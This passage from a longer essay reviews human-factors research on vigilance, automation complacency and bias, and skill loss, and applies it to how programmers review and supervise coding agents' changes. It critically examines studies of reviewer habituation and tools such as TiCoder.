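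Participants in Mackworth's experiment knew what a double step was and could see one easily when alert. A code reviewer often doesn't know what the fault will look like, and has to work out what the code does and compare it with what it should do. Being more alert would probably not have exposed most of the silent defects that people missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" for monitoring with little to process, in which a person waits for something rare but critical, as when driving on an empty motorway. They use "sustained attention" for continuous, active processing of many things, as when driving through a city at rush hour. Careful code review is much more like city driving. Not all researchers separate the terms this way, but if they are different abilities, we can't assume that Mackworth's curve applies to both.

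Reviewers may still get tired. Shalev opens with the example of proofreading, where a spelling mistake is easy to find in one sentence but harder to find in a long text. Some of the tasks that See and colleagues analysed used letters or digits instead of lights and tones, and people became less sensitive in those too, at least by the usual measures. However, the targets were things like a blurred zero among other blurred digits, and recognising a zero is very different from recognising that a function handles cancelled charges incorrectly.

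Some work around software fits Mackworth's experiment better. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* discusses the analysts who defend computer networks. They search through large numbers of automatic alerts, most of them false, for the few that indicate a real attack. The work is monotonous and requires attention for long periods. A programmer who watches a coding agent's log scroll past, ready to stop it if it does something dangerous, is in a similar position. The agent sets the pace, the dangerous step may be over in a second, and nearly every step before it was harmless. Among the stages of supervision that Park and colleagues identified, vigilance research applies most directly to monitoring. Reading the finished change afterwards is a different activity, even if the same person does it.

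### Breaks, shorter reviews and planted faults

In vigilance tasks, at least half of the decline in performance happens in the first 15 minutes, and the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes. These times come from people watching for simple signals that they couldn't look at twice, so they don't show when someone reading code starts to miss more, or justify limiting code reviews to half an hour.

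Ordinary review records can't easily show whether reviewers get worse at finding faults as they go on. A reviewer who finds fewer faults near the end of a long change may be tired or short of time, or the last files may contain fewer faults. Reviewers might also improve as they go, because the first files help them understand the later ones. A convincing test would plant equally difficult faults in files, randomize the order of the files, and record both the faults reviewers missed and the sound code they questioned. If reviewers caught fewer faults and questioned less sound code over time, they would be requiring stronger evidence before flagging a fault or ceasing to respond. If they caught fewer faults but questioned no less sound code, they would be getting worse at telling good code from bad.

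Breaks are easier to recommend, because they take little effort to arrange and both explanations of the decrement predict that they will help. Mackworth's participants needed half an hour of rest to recover fully, but Jenkins's interruptions lasted only 30 seconds. Feedback also reduces or removes the decrement. Vigilance researchers can give feedback immediately because they know where the signals are, but code reviewers mostly learn about a missed fault weeks later, if anyone traces it back to them.

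Planted faults would provide some of the missing feedback. Airport security uses a version of this. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. The planted weapons make targets more common, so the screener has less reason to expect a bag without a weapon. They also show how many targets the screener misses, which is otherwise very hard to find out because an unnoticed weapon leaves no record at the checkpoint.

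Vigilance experiments give some reason to expect this to work. People who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals have become rare. Artificial signals added to a clock test reduced the decline in performance, but only when they resembled the real ones. That condition is hard to meet in code. Planting misspelt variable names would teach reviewers to find misspellings, but to help them catch the refund fault, a team would have to keep inventing mistakes that only someone who knew the billing rules would recognise, and make sure every one was removed before release.

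Planted faults would also increase false alarms if they work by lowering the criterion, as the results of Baddeley and Colquhoun suggest. In the example of 1,000 changes, suppose they lowered the criterion of a reviewer with a d' of 2 from 1 to 0.5. The reviewer would miss about 15 of the 50 real faults instead of 25, but would question about 63 sound changes instead of 22. Catching those ten extra faults would therefore add about 40 unnecessary objections, each of which a colleague has to read and answer. To reduce misses without adding false alarms, a team would have to raise sensitivity, for instance with better tests or reviewers who know the system well.

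## Why people check less as automation proves reliable

A reviewer who only glances at a coding agent's change because the last fifty were fine is being partly sensible. Those fifty changes are evidence of the agent's reliability, and ignoring them when reading the next one would waste time. The argument about passive supervisors depends on the stronger claim that people cut their checking by more than the machine's record justifies. This is what automation complacency means, and it is much harder to show than a drop in checking.

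### Missed failures in a flight simulator

The first experimental evidence came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

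The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants reliability stayed low or stayed high, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others.

The steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the finding isn't simply that good automation makes people careless. When an aid's reliability keeps changing, its user remembers that it can fail, whereas someone with a steady aid, even a mediocre one, can settle into a fixed habit of checking. Reviewers might therefore stay more careful with a coding agent that is good at some tasks and visibly bad at others than with one that fails equally often at everything. This is a guess, though, based on a flight simulator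 study whose participants were not reading code.

When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures when they looked. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, missed signals even though they had no other task. In the flight simulator, the steering and fuel tasks competed for attention with a display that seemed to work without supervision.

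That makes the experiment a better model than the clock for a programmer who approves agents' changes between other work. It also suggests that setting aside time for review might help even if the reviewer trusts the agent as much as before. But the experiment tested only whether people looked, and a code reviewer who looks may still miss the fault.

### Following the machine's advice, or its silence

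While complacency concerns monitoring, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid over other available evidence when making decisions. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) divided the resulting errors into two types. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid didn't indicate it, and a commission error is following the aid's recommendation although other valid information contradicts it. Participants did a simulated flight task with or without an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid made both types of error and monitored worse than those without it.

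Experienced people make commission errors too. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle in response to such an alert, not shut it down.

In programming, the aid is often the automatic checks. The participant in the timetable task who assumed the solution was correct because the checks had passed made an omission error. A commission error would involve trusting the aid despite a reason to doubt it. For example, a reviewer might notice that a billing function never mentions refunds, ask the agent about it, and approve the change because the agent replies that another part of the program handles them. The missing refunds gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the code, and the reviewer could have opened the other file to check.

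Some cases are hard to classify, such as when Dissanayake and colleagues' participants produced evidence of a fault but did not recognise it. If they disregarded the evidence because the checks had passed, they made a commission error, but they may instead have misread it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both problems and concluded that they overlap, with attention central to each. The refund example fits this conclusion, since the reviewer who accepts the agent's answer has failed to look at something, just like the participant who didn't look at the monitoring display. Other reviewers might open the file, see that it doesn't handle refunds either, and still believe the agent, which is harder to explain by attention alone.

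Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The finding about teams matters for code review, where the second reader is supposed to catch what the first one missed. If both take the passing checks as proof that the code works, the second reading adds little.

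### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected to calling people complacent because they had missed a failure. An operator with several displays can't watch them all constantly, and should look less often at one that seldom needs attention. Sooner or later that one will fail while the operator is looking elsewhere, even if they divide their attention as well as anyone could. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought poor design might be at fault instead.

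A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an operator looks at a gauge every T minutes. Each look costs c, because it takes attention from other work. Failures begin at random, λ of them per minute on average, and each costs k for every minute that it goes unnoticed. A failure waits T/2 minutes on average until the next look, so the total cost per minute is

c/T + λkT/2

and it is lowest when

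T = √(2c/(λk))

If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so an operator who used to look every minute should now look every ten. If an experimenter counts a failure as detected only when the operator notices it within a minute, the operator's score falls from 100% to 10%, even though they are looking as often as they should.

To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less than was justified, and a low detection rate doesn't establish that. To work out how much checking was justified, the researcher has to know how often the machine fails, how much harm a missed failure does and how much effort a check takes.

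Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted such a test in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned penalties for departing from it, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation did incur higher penalties. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. If growing trust had caused the higher penalties, the monitoring should have become less efficient.

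Their model also complicates Moray's objection. In this simulation, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so people had no reason to monitor more reliable automation differently. How much less checking a good record justifies depends on the task, and the square-root rule above holds only under its assumptions.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it each participant looked at. Participants looked at too little, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who verified least. This is better evidence of complacency than missed failures are, because it measures the checking itself. Moray could still have replied that verifying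 every diagnosis completely may not be worth the time.

### What a good record is worth

Moray's objection justifies less checking only when people are right about how reliable the machine is, and a code reviewer can easily be wrong. Fifty good changes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem. If 6% of an agent's changes were faulty, fifty in a row would still be sound nearly one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

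The reviewer also doesn't know that all fifty were good, only that nobody has found anything wrong with them. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and the reviewer notices one fault in five. Out of 100 changes, the reviewer sees two bad ones and concludes that the agent is right 98% of the time. Because the reviewer counts each missed fault as a success, they have a reason to check less, and then they will notice even fewer faults. The reviewer could be checking as much as their beliefs justify and still be checking too little for the agent's actual failure rate.

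According to Aerossurance, the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposes dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. A reviewer who doesn't know about the eight missed faults needs better information, but the figures won't do much to change a reviewer who already knows about them and approves anyway, perhaps because careful checking isn't worth the effort.

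### People who review agents' code repeatedly

The most direct evidence about code reviewers comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They used records of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to fairly popular open-source projects on GitHub between January and July 2025. From these they selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, which gave them 11,429 reviews, and put each person's reviews in order. They then compared early reviews with late ones:

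| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

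Approval rose for the typical reviewer, but by less than the first row shows. The tenths pool everyone's reviews, so people who reviewed a lot count for more. When Yu and colleagues averaged over reviewers instead, approval rose from 30.5% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

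Yu and colleagues found good evidence that reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. They collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the time when a human had written the code and 30.7% when an agent had. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten percentage points higher. However, this evidence compares groups of reviewers, because only 26 people had enough data for the researchers to follow them individually.

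Approvals of human code also fell, and programmers may have begun giving routine changes to agents and keeping the difficult ones. That would make agents' code easier to approve and human code harder, even if reviewers hadn't changed. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because a difficult change can be short.

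#### The missing measurement

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, as they acknowledge. Without it, nobody can tell whether the reviewers became complacent. As an invented example, take 1,000 changes, and suppose that reviewers at first approve 90% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the unacceptable ones. To get an approval rate of 27.9%, about 224 of the changes must be acceptable. The approval rate could then rise to 42.4% because the agents improved or because the reviewers relaxed:

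| | Acceptable changes | Total approved | Unacceptable changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 224 | 279 | 78 |
| Later, if only the agents improved | 405 | 424 | 60 |
| Later, if only the reviewers relaxed | 224 | 424 | 223 |

The approval rate is the same whether the number of bad changes that get through falls by about a quarter or nearly triples.

Approvals could also have risen because the work needed fewer rounds of review. A person can review the same pull request several times, and reviews that only left comments fell from about 61% of all reviews to 52%. If a typical change once took two rounds of comments before the reviewer approved it, and later took one, approvals would rise from a third of reviews to half, even though the reviewer approved every change in both periods.

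To try to separate the effect of experience from that of time, Yu and colleagues estimated how each reviewer's approval depended on the number of reviews done so far and on the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%, so they attribute the change to experience. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and half of these reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so there is little data for separating the two effects.

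They also looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. They take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than any one agent's code. But all three agents received updates during 2025, so their code could have improved over the same period.

#### Fewer comments and longer waits

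Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because comments fell. By habituation, they mean that reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Moray's objection applies to this argument, because a reviewer with good grounds for trusting an agent should inspect its work less. A drop in effort therefore doesn't show that the trust was unjustified.

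Comments are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a reviewer can read a good change line by line and write nothing. The more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.56. But people mostly comment on code when they want something changed, so better code would both raise approval rates and reduce comments.

The longer waits are even harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues measured the time from when the agent opened the pull request to when the person submitted a review, and most of that time was waiting. They suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog or gave agents' changes low priority. They conclude that people spent less time actively inspecting code, but they had no record of how long anyone spent reading it.

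A better test would take agents' changes from early and late in each reviewer's record, remove the dates, and have other programmers search them thoroughly for faults. If reviewers had approved a larger share of the faulty changes in the later period, while the agents' code was no better, they would have relaxed without good reason. The consequences of a missed fault would still matter, since a quick look may be enough for a spelling correction in the documentation but not for a change to a payment system.

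### The follow-up

Three months later, in September 2026, a partly different team reanalyzed the same 11,429 reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) and found the same rise in approvals. This confirms the calculation but isn't an independent replication, because it used the same people and reviews.

The researchers also analyzed 10,104 comments that people had written on specific lines of code. If reviewers were paying less attention as they gained experience, their comments should have become emptier. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The drop in words per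 review in the first study therefore came almost entirely from people writing fewer comments.

This counts somewhat against habituation, though a reviewer who skims most changes could still write a good comment on the rare one that looks wrong. Yu and colleagues found that changes in the approval rate helped predict later changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, with little sign of the reverse. They had expected the language of the comments to deteriorate first and serve as an early warning.

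Yu and colleagues did detect a change with a language model that represents the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers. People's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the same comments had been randomly shuffled, but different people changed in different directions. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a drift in personal style and suggest that teams could use it to monitor habituation. It could equally mean that people had moved on to other parts of the software. The classifier they built on this measure predicted whether a comment came late in a person's record, not whether that person had stopped checking properly. On the usual combined score, it did only slightly better than always guessing "late" (0.74 against 0.71).

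The follow-up doesn't measure the quality of the agents' code either. Yu and colleagues say the rate of defects found after merging would be the cleanest test.

### Countermeasures

Some experimental evidence supports letting people experience failures during training. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, some participants met rare failures of the diagnostic aid while learning to use it. They later verified its advice more thoroughly than the others, although still not completely. This is compatible with the conclusion that simple practice doesn't help, because practice with a reliable aid mostly teaches people that it works. A team could copy the method by giving new reviewers agent-written changes with known faults before they review real ones. It is uncertain how long the effect would last, since one visible failure may make people careful only briefly.

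In later laboratory work, Skitka and her colleagues found that automation bias also decreased when they held people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A code reviewer's name is already on the approval, but that creates little accountability if nobody traces missed faults back to the review.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' changes, but they didn't test this. Rotation would help if experienced reviewers approve more changes because they have stopped looking, since a newcomer will look harder. But experienced reviewers may instead approve more because they have learned what the agent does well. Rotation would then waste that knowledge and give the work to someone who may also know less about the software, a drawback that the study's data can't measure.

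Their other main proposal, also untested, is to audit long runs of approvals by having a second person inspect the changes. Whether a run is suspicious depends on how often reviewers normally approve. At an approval rate of 42.4%, any given ten reviews in a row would all end in approval by chance about once in 5,300 times. In a team that approves 90% of changes, this would happen 35% of the time, so the audit would mostly flag people doing ordinary work.

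Auditing a random sample of approved changes would avoid this problem and provide the measurement that both studies lack. If a second reviewer carefully inspected 100 approved changes and found eight faulty ones, the first reviewer would learn that the agent's record was worse than it had seemed. The second reviewer would miss some faults too, so eight would be a minimum.

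## What programmers lose when they do not write the code: understanding and practice

A careful second look exposes a fault only if the reviewer can recognise it. To catch the billing fault, a reviewer had to know that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out, and see that the code wouldn't do that. Someone who writes such a function has a better chance of noticing, because they have to decide how it treats each kind of record. They also practise tracing wrong results to their causes, which helps with the next program. When an agent writes the function, the programmer may miss out on both this understanding and the practice. That makes the program harder to review now, and the lack of practice could make every review harder in a few years.

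### Taking over from an expert system

People perform worse when they have to take over from automation that they weren't actively working with. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They compared five levels of control:

- The person decided alone.
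- The system made recommendations and the person decided.
- The system decided, but acted only if the person agreed.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system acted alone.

When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who had left everything to it took longer to decide. They also had lower situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as people who worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task.

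Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. People who make a decision themselves have to work out how the facts bear on it, which they can skip when they watch a system decide. This would explain why people did better at the intermediate levels of automation, where they still took part in the decision.

Endsley and David Kaber continued this work in 1999 with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people did a simulated control task that the researchers split into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and implementing it. Automating the implementation helped most while the system worked, but people who had no part in implementing recovered worse when it failed. Coding agents also take over the implementation, and probably some of the choosing, because writing a function involves many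 small decisions that the request doesn't specify.

For a code change, situation awareness means knowing which lines changed, what they do, and what they will break. A side-by-side display of the old and new versions shows only which lines changed. In the timetable task, anyone could see the "less than or equal to". A reviewer also had to work out that it joins a class ending at ten o'clock to one starting then, and foresee that people using the timetable would find one booking where there should be two. If Endsley and Kiris's result carries over, reviewers of an agent's code will mostly know what changed but be much less sure what it means.

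The out-of-the-loop problem may carry over to code review only in part. The study participants lost time, and a reviewer can usually spend another half-hour on a change. The problem leads to a missed fault only when the reviewer stops before understanding the code.

### Checking the app instead of the code

Programmers who use an agent may hardly look at the code. In *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 11 students with development experience each worked for two 20-minute sessions. In one session they used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answered questions and proposed changes that they applied themselves. In the other they used Cursor's agent, which edited the files directly. Each student worked once on their own project and once on an unfamiliar web application, and the researchers randomised which tool they used for each project.

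The researchers divided each session into cycles, from one prompt to the next. With the chat assistant, students read the code in 62% of cycles on the unfamiliar application and 73% on their own project. With the agent, these figures dropped to 34% and 29%. Students looked at the running app in 83% of cycles with the agent, up from 47% with the chat assistant, and their most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the app without reading anything. The share of prompts that asked how the code worked, or for a piece of code and where to put it, fell from 46% with the chat assistant to 6% with the agent.

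Running the app is a good way to find some faults, such as a save button that does nothing, and may be faster than reading the code, but it doesn't help with cases that nobody tries. The tools partly explain the move away from the code, since someone who has to paste in a change must open the file anyway. Still, students saw less of the code when they used an agent, and this is the study's best-supported result. It compares each student with themselves, and it remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

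Schutz and colleagues didn't test how well the students understood the code, but they cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues that did. In it, students who built a website with an agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot, and had more trouble adding to it. Students who took less care, for instance by accepting edits automatically, tended to understand less.

#### The brain recordings

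The students also wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Schutz and colleagues estimated motivation by comparing a type of brain wave on the left and right sides of the front of the head. Relatively more activity on the left suggests that a person is drawn towards the task, and less suggests that they want to withdraw. They estimated mental load from the ratio of two types of wave, which rises when people have to hold more in mind.

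With the agent, the motivation measure stayed near neutral, even when students worked on their own projects. With the chat assistant, it leaned towards engagement on their own projects and moved in both directions from neutral on the unfamiliar code. The load measure was higher with the agent on both tasks. On students' own projects, it was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and twice with the chat assistant, compared with about 1.6 and 1.3 times on the unfamiliar code. The researchers call the neutral readings "interest atrophy", a weakening of people's investment in results they didn't produce.

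Eleven people are too few to support a claim that large. The headset failed in two sessions, so the readings for students using an agent on their own projects come from only three people, who are compared with six different people using the chat assistant on theirs. People's brains differ in left-right balance even at rest, and the motivation measure didn't adjust for this. The researchers had nearly 8,000 two-second samples, but these came from the same few people. For these reasons, they described the EEG results without testing them statistically. A neutral reading could also come from someone who cares about the project and is calmly waiting to see whether the change works. Two short sessions also can't show "atrophy", which implies a decline over time.

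The load result has similar weaknesses. It gives some reason to doubt that delegating to an agent makes programming restful, but the students asked the agent for bigger changes and described them in more detail, so they may have been attempting more. By contrast, Schutz and colleagues mention a study by Chen and colleagues in which developers needed less effort to finish tasks with an agent than with a code-suggestion tool, though they didn't always understand what the agent had done.

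### Reading with an AI's help

A programmer who doesn't understand an agent's code can ask an AI to explain it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested how this affects the reader. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask Google's Gemini anything in a window on a second screen. After each piece, they answered four multiple-choice questions without the AI but with the code still in view.

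The researchers measured mental load with a method used to study distracted driving. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the response. Reactions were 11.2% slower when students had the AI, excluding periods when the students were typing. Their questionnaire ratings of how demanding the work felt did not differ significantly with and without the AI. However, they filled in the questionnaires after answering the questions, so the ratings may partly reflect a stage when nobody had the AI.

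White and colleagues attribute the extra load to a second task. Besides understanding the code, the reader has to write prompts, read long replies, switch between windows and compare the AI's account with their own. Several students described doing this, especially with complicated code. Around a quarter relied on the explanations instead of the code. One wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code."

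Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the AI was gone. The researchers suggest that students who had used it had built a weaker understanding and had to work harder to answer. The scores don't support this, since they were 3.22 out of 4 after using the AI and 3.23 without it. But the questions were too easy to reveal much, because students got all four right about half the time. Extra mental load can also be a good sign, because a careful reader should compare an explanation with the code, and that takes effort.

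Nobody in this experiment wrote the code, with or without the AI, so it can't show what programmers learn by writing code. It does weaken one possible reply to the argument, which is that programmers can let AI write the code because its explanations will restore the understanding they lose. The students got explanations on request and did no better, although harder code might have shown a benefit. Half of them had rarely or never used such tools, and practised users may find the second task easier.

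### Learning a new library

The evidence on practice is better, and comes from a randomised experiment on people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records and handling missing ones. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

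The quiz tested three abilities that a person needs to check AI-written code: finding errors, reading code, and understanding the ideas behind the library. It did not ask people to write code, so that syntax errors, which a web search or an AI can easily fix, would affect the scores less.

People who had used AI averaged about 50%, and the others about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, which the paper gives as 17% but is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The recordings fit that explanation, but the comparison between question types wasn't planned in advance.

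The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 people into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
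| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. The highest-scoring group had only two people. The difference doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to learn, or who found Trio easier, may have asked better questions. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest as well as the lowest-scoring, which suggests that some of them were struggling to begin with.

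Experiments outside programming also suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on whether people still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students who practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. The review points out that these trials randomised the software people got, not the thinking they did, so it remains an inference that doing the work themselves explains the difference.

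Shen and Tamkin's result has limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and Anthropic, which supported the study and published its own account of it, says the study doesn't show whether the scores predict longer-term skill. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could, but many jobs allow more time for learning. Participants also couldn't use AI on the quiz, whereas a reviewer at work could ask it for help with Trio. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent's user can do even less of the thinking, though they didn't test this.

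### Failing to acquire a skill and losing one

The participants in this experiment had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose, but the AI group learned less about it than they would have without AI. Bainbridge describes a different problem, in which experienced operators get worse at controlling a plant because they rarely do it. The usual example is the decline of pilots' manual flying skills.

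More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Experienced programmers can evidently fail to learn something new when AI does it for them. But this doesn't show that using AI makes them worse at finding errors in code they already know how to read. Neither do the experiments by Schutz and colleagues and White and colleagues, which were short sessions with students.

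To find out, researchers would have to test how well experienced programmers find and explain faults without AI, have some of them work mainly through agents for months while others kept writing code, and then test everyone again. The study would be hard to run. Many developers in METR's follow-up held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In the first two pilots for the Trio experiment, about 35% and 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

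Whether programmers fail to acquire skills or lose ones they already had affects what a team should worry about. If they mostly fail to acquire skills, the team can rely on its current senior reviewers for years, but it may have trouble replacing them, and everyone will be weaker at checking code that uses unfamiliar libraries. If programmers also lose skills, the senior reviewers are already getting worse. Someone who never learned how Trio handles errors needs to be taught, while a rusty veteran may only need to write some code now and then. The evidence on programming so far is mainly about acquiring skills.

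### The skills that supervision exercises

Defenders of AI-assisted programming can reply that supervising an agent is practice too. A supervisor reads code, specifies what it must do and tests the result, all skills that checking depends on. Programmers also never wrote most of the code they worked with. White and colleagues cite estimates that developers have spent up to 70% of their time reading and understanding code, much of it presumably written by coworkers. On this view, someone who stops typing out functions loses the least important part of the job.

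This reply is right about specifying. In the experiment by Schutz and colleagues, 55% of prompts to the agent added some specification, such as a constraint on the result, compared with 32% of prompts to the chat assistant. On students' own projects, the figures were 79% and 39%. Testing may also benefit, as it seems to have for some of the professionals Huang and colleagues observed.

Supervising agents is weaker practice for reading code, because supervisors don't have to read it, and the students who used an agent read less. It may also be weak practice for finding the cause of an error, because an agent often fixes its own errors before anyone sees them. This removes the experience that apparently taught people most about Trio. Practice works best when people learn whether they were right. A programmer who writes a wrong line often gets an error message within seconds, while a reviewer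 who approves one may never find out. A programmer could therefore supervise agents for years and become very good at describing what they want, without getting better at noticing when the code does something else.

Programmers can practice less without producing worse software, at least at first. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 student programmers do some tasks with Copilot's chat and others without help. With Copilot, they spent less time generating ideas and had fewer creative moments, but their code was more often correct. A team might reasonably accept that tradeoff on a routine task, but it is worse when the AI makes a mistake that only someone who had thought about the problem would notice.

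### Designs that restore understanding

Some tools are designed to make programmers think about what the code should do before they judge it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested an early example, TiCoder, with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). When a programmer asks for a function, TiCoder generates several versions of it along with some tests. It then shows the programmer a test and asks whether a correct function should pass it. If the programmer says yes, TiCoder discards every version that fails the test. If the programmer says no, it discards every version that passes.

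One task called for a function that accepts two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the programmer to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The programmer may not have considered three sequences, and has to decide before reading any code.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one under each of three conditions. Every task came with five versions of a function, four of them faulty, and participants had to say which one was correct, if any:

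| What participants did first | Correct answers | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Judged two tests as pass or fail | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the expected results of two tests | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and the lower load in both test conditions were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Part of the improvement probably came from having less to check, because participants who judged the tests correctly saw only three or four versions instead of five. That alone seems unlikely to explain a doubling, since a blind guess is right 20% of the time among five versions and 33% among three.

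A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct version of the code. For one task, participants had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test that gave 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 agreed that it was right. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 0 and half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have objected if the test had wrongly given 3. That would be the same kind of mistake as approving wrong code.

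TiCoder's way of choosing questions is also poor at exposing a misunderstanding that all the AI's versions share, because it prefers tests that divide the versions evenly. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group by the larger. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, and a test that all pass or all fail scores 0. Suppose TiCoder had generated several versions of the timetable function, and some joined classes that meet at ten o'clock while others kept them apart. A test of that case would score well, and the programmer would probably see it. But if every version of the billing function ignored refunds, a test with a refund would score 0 and go to the bottom of the list.

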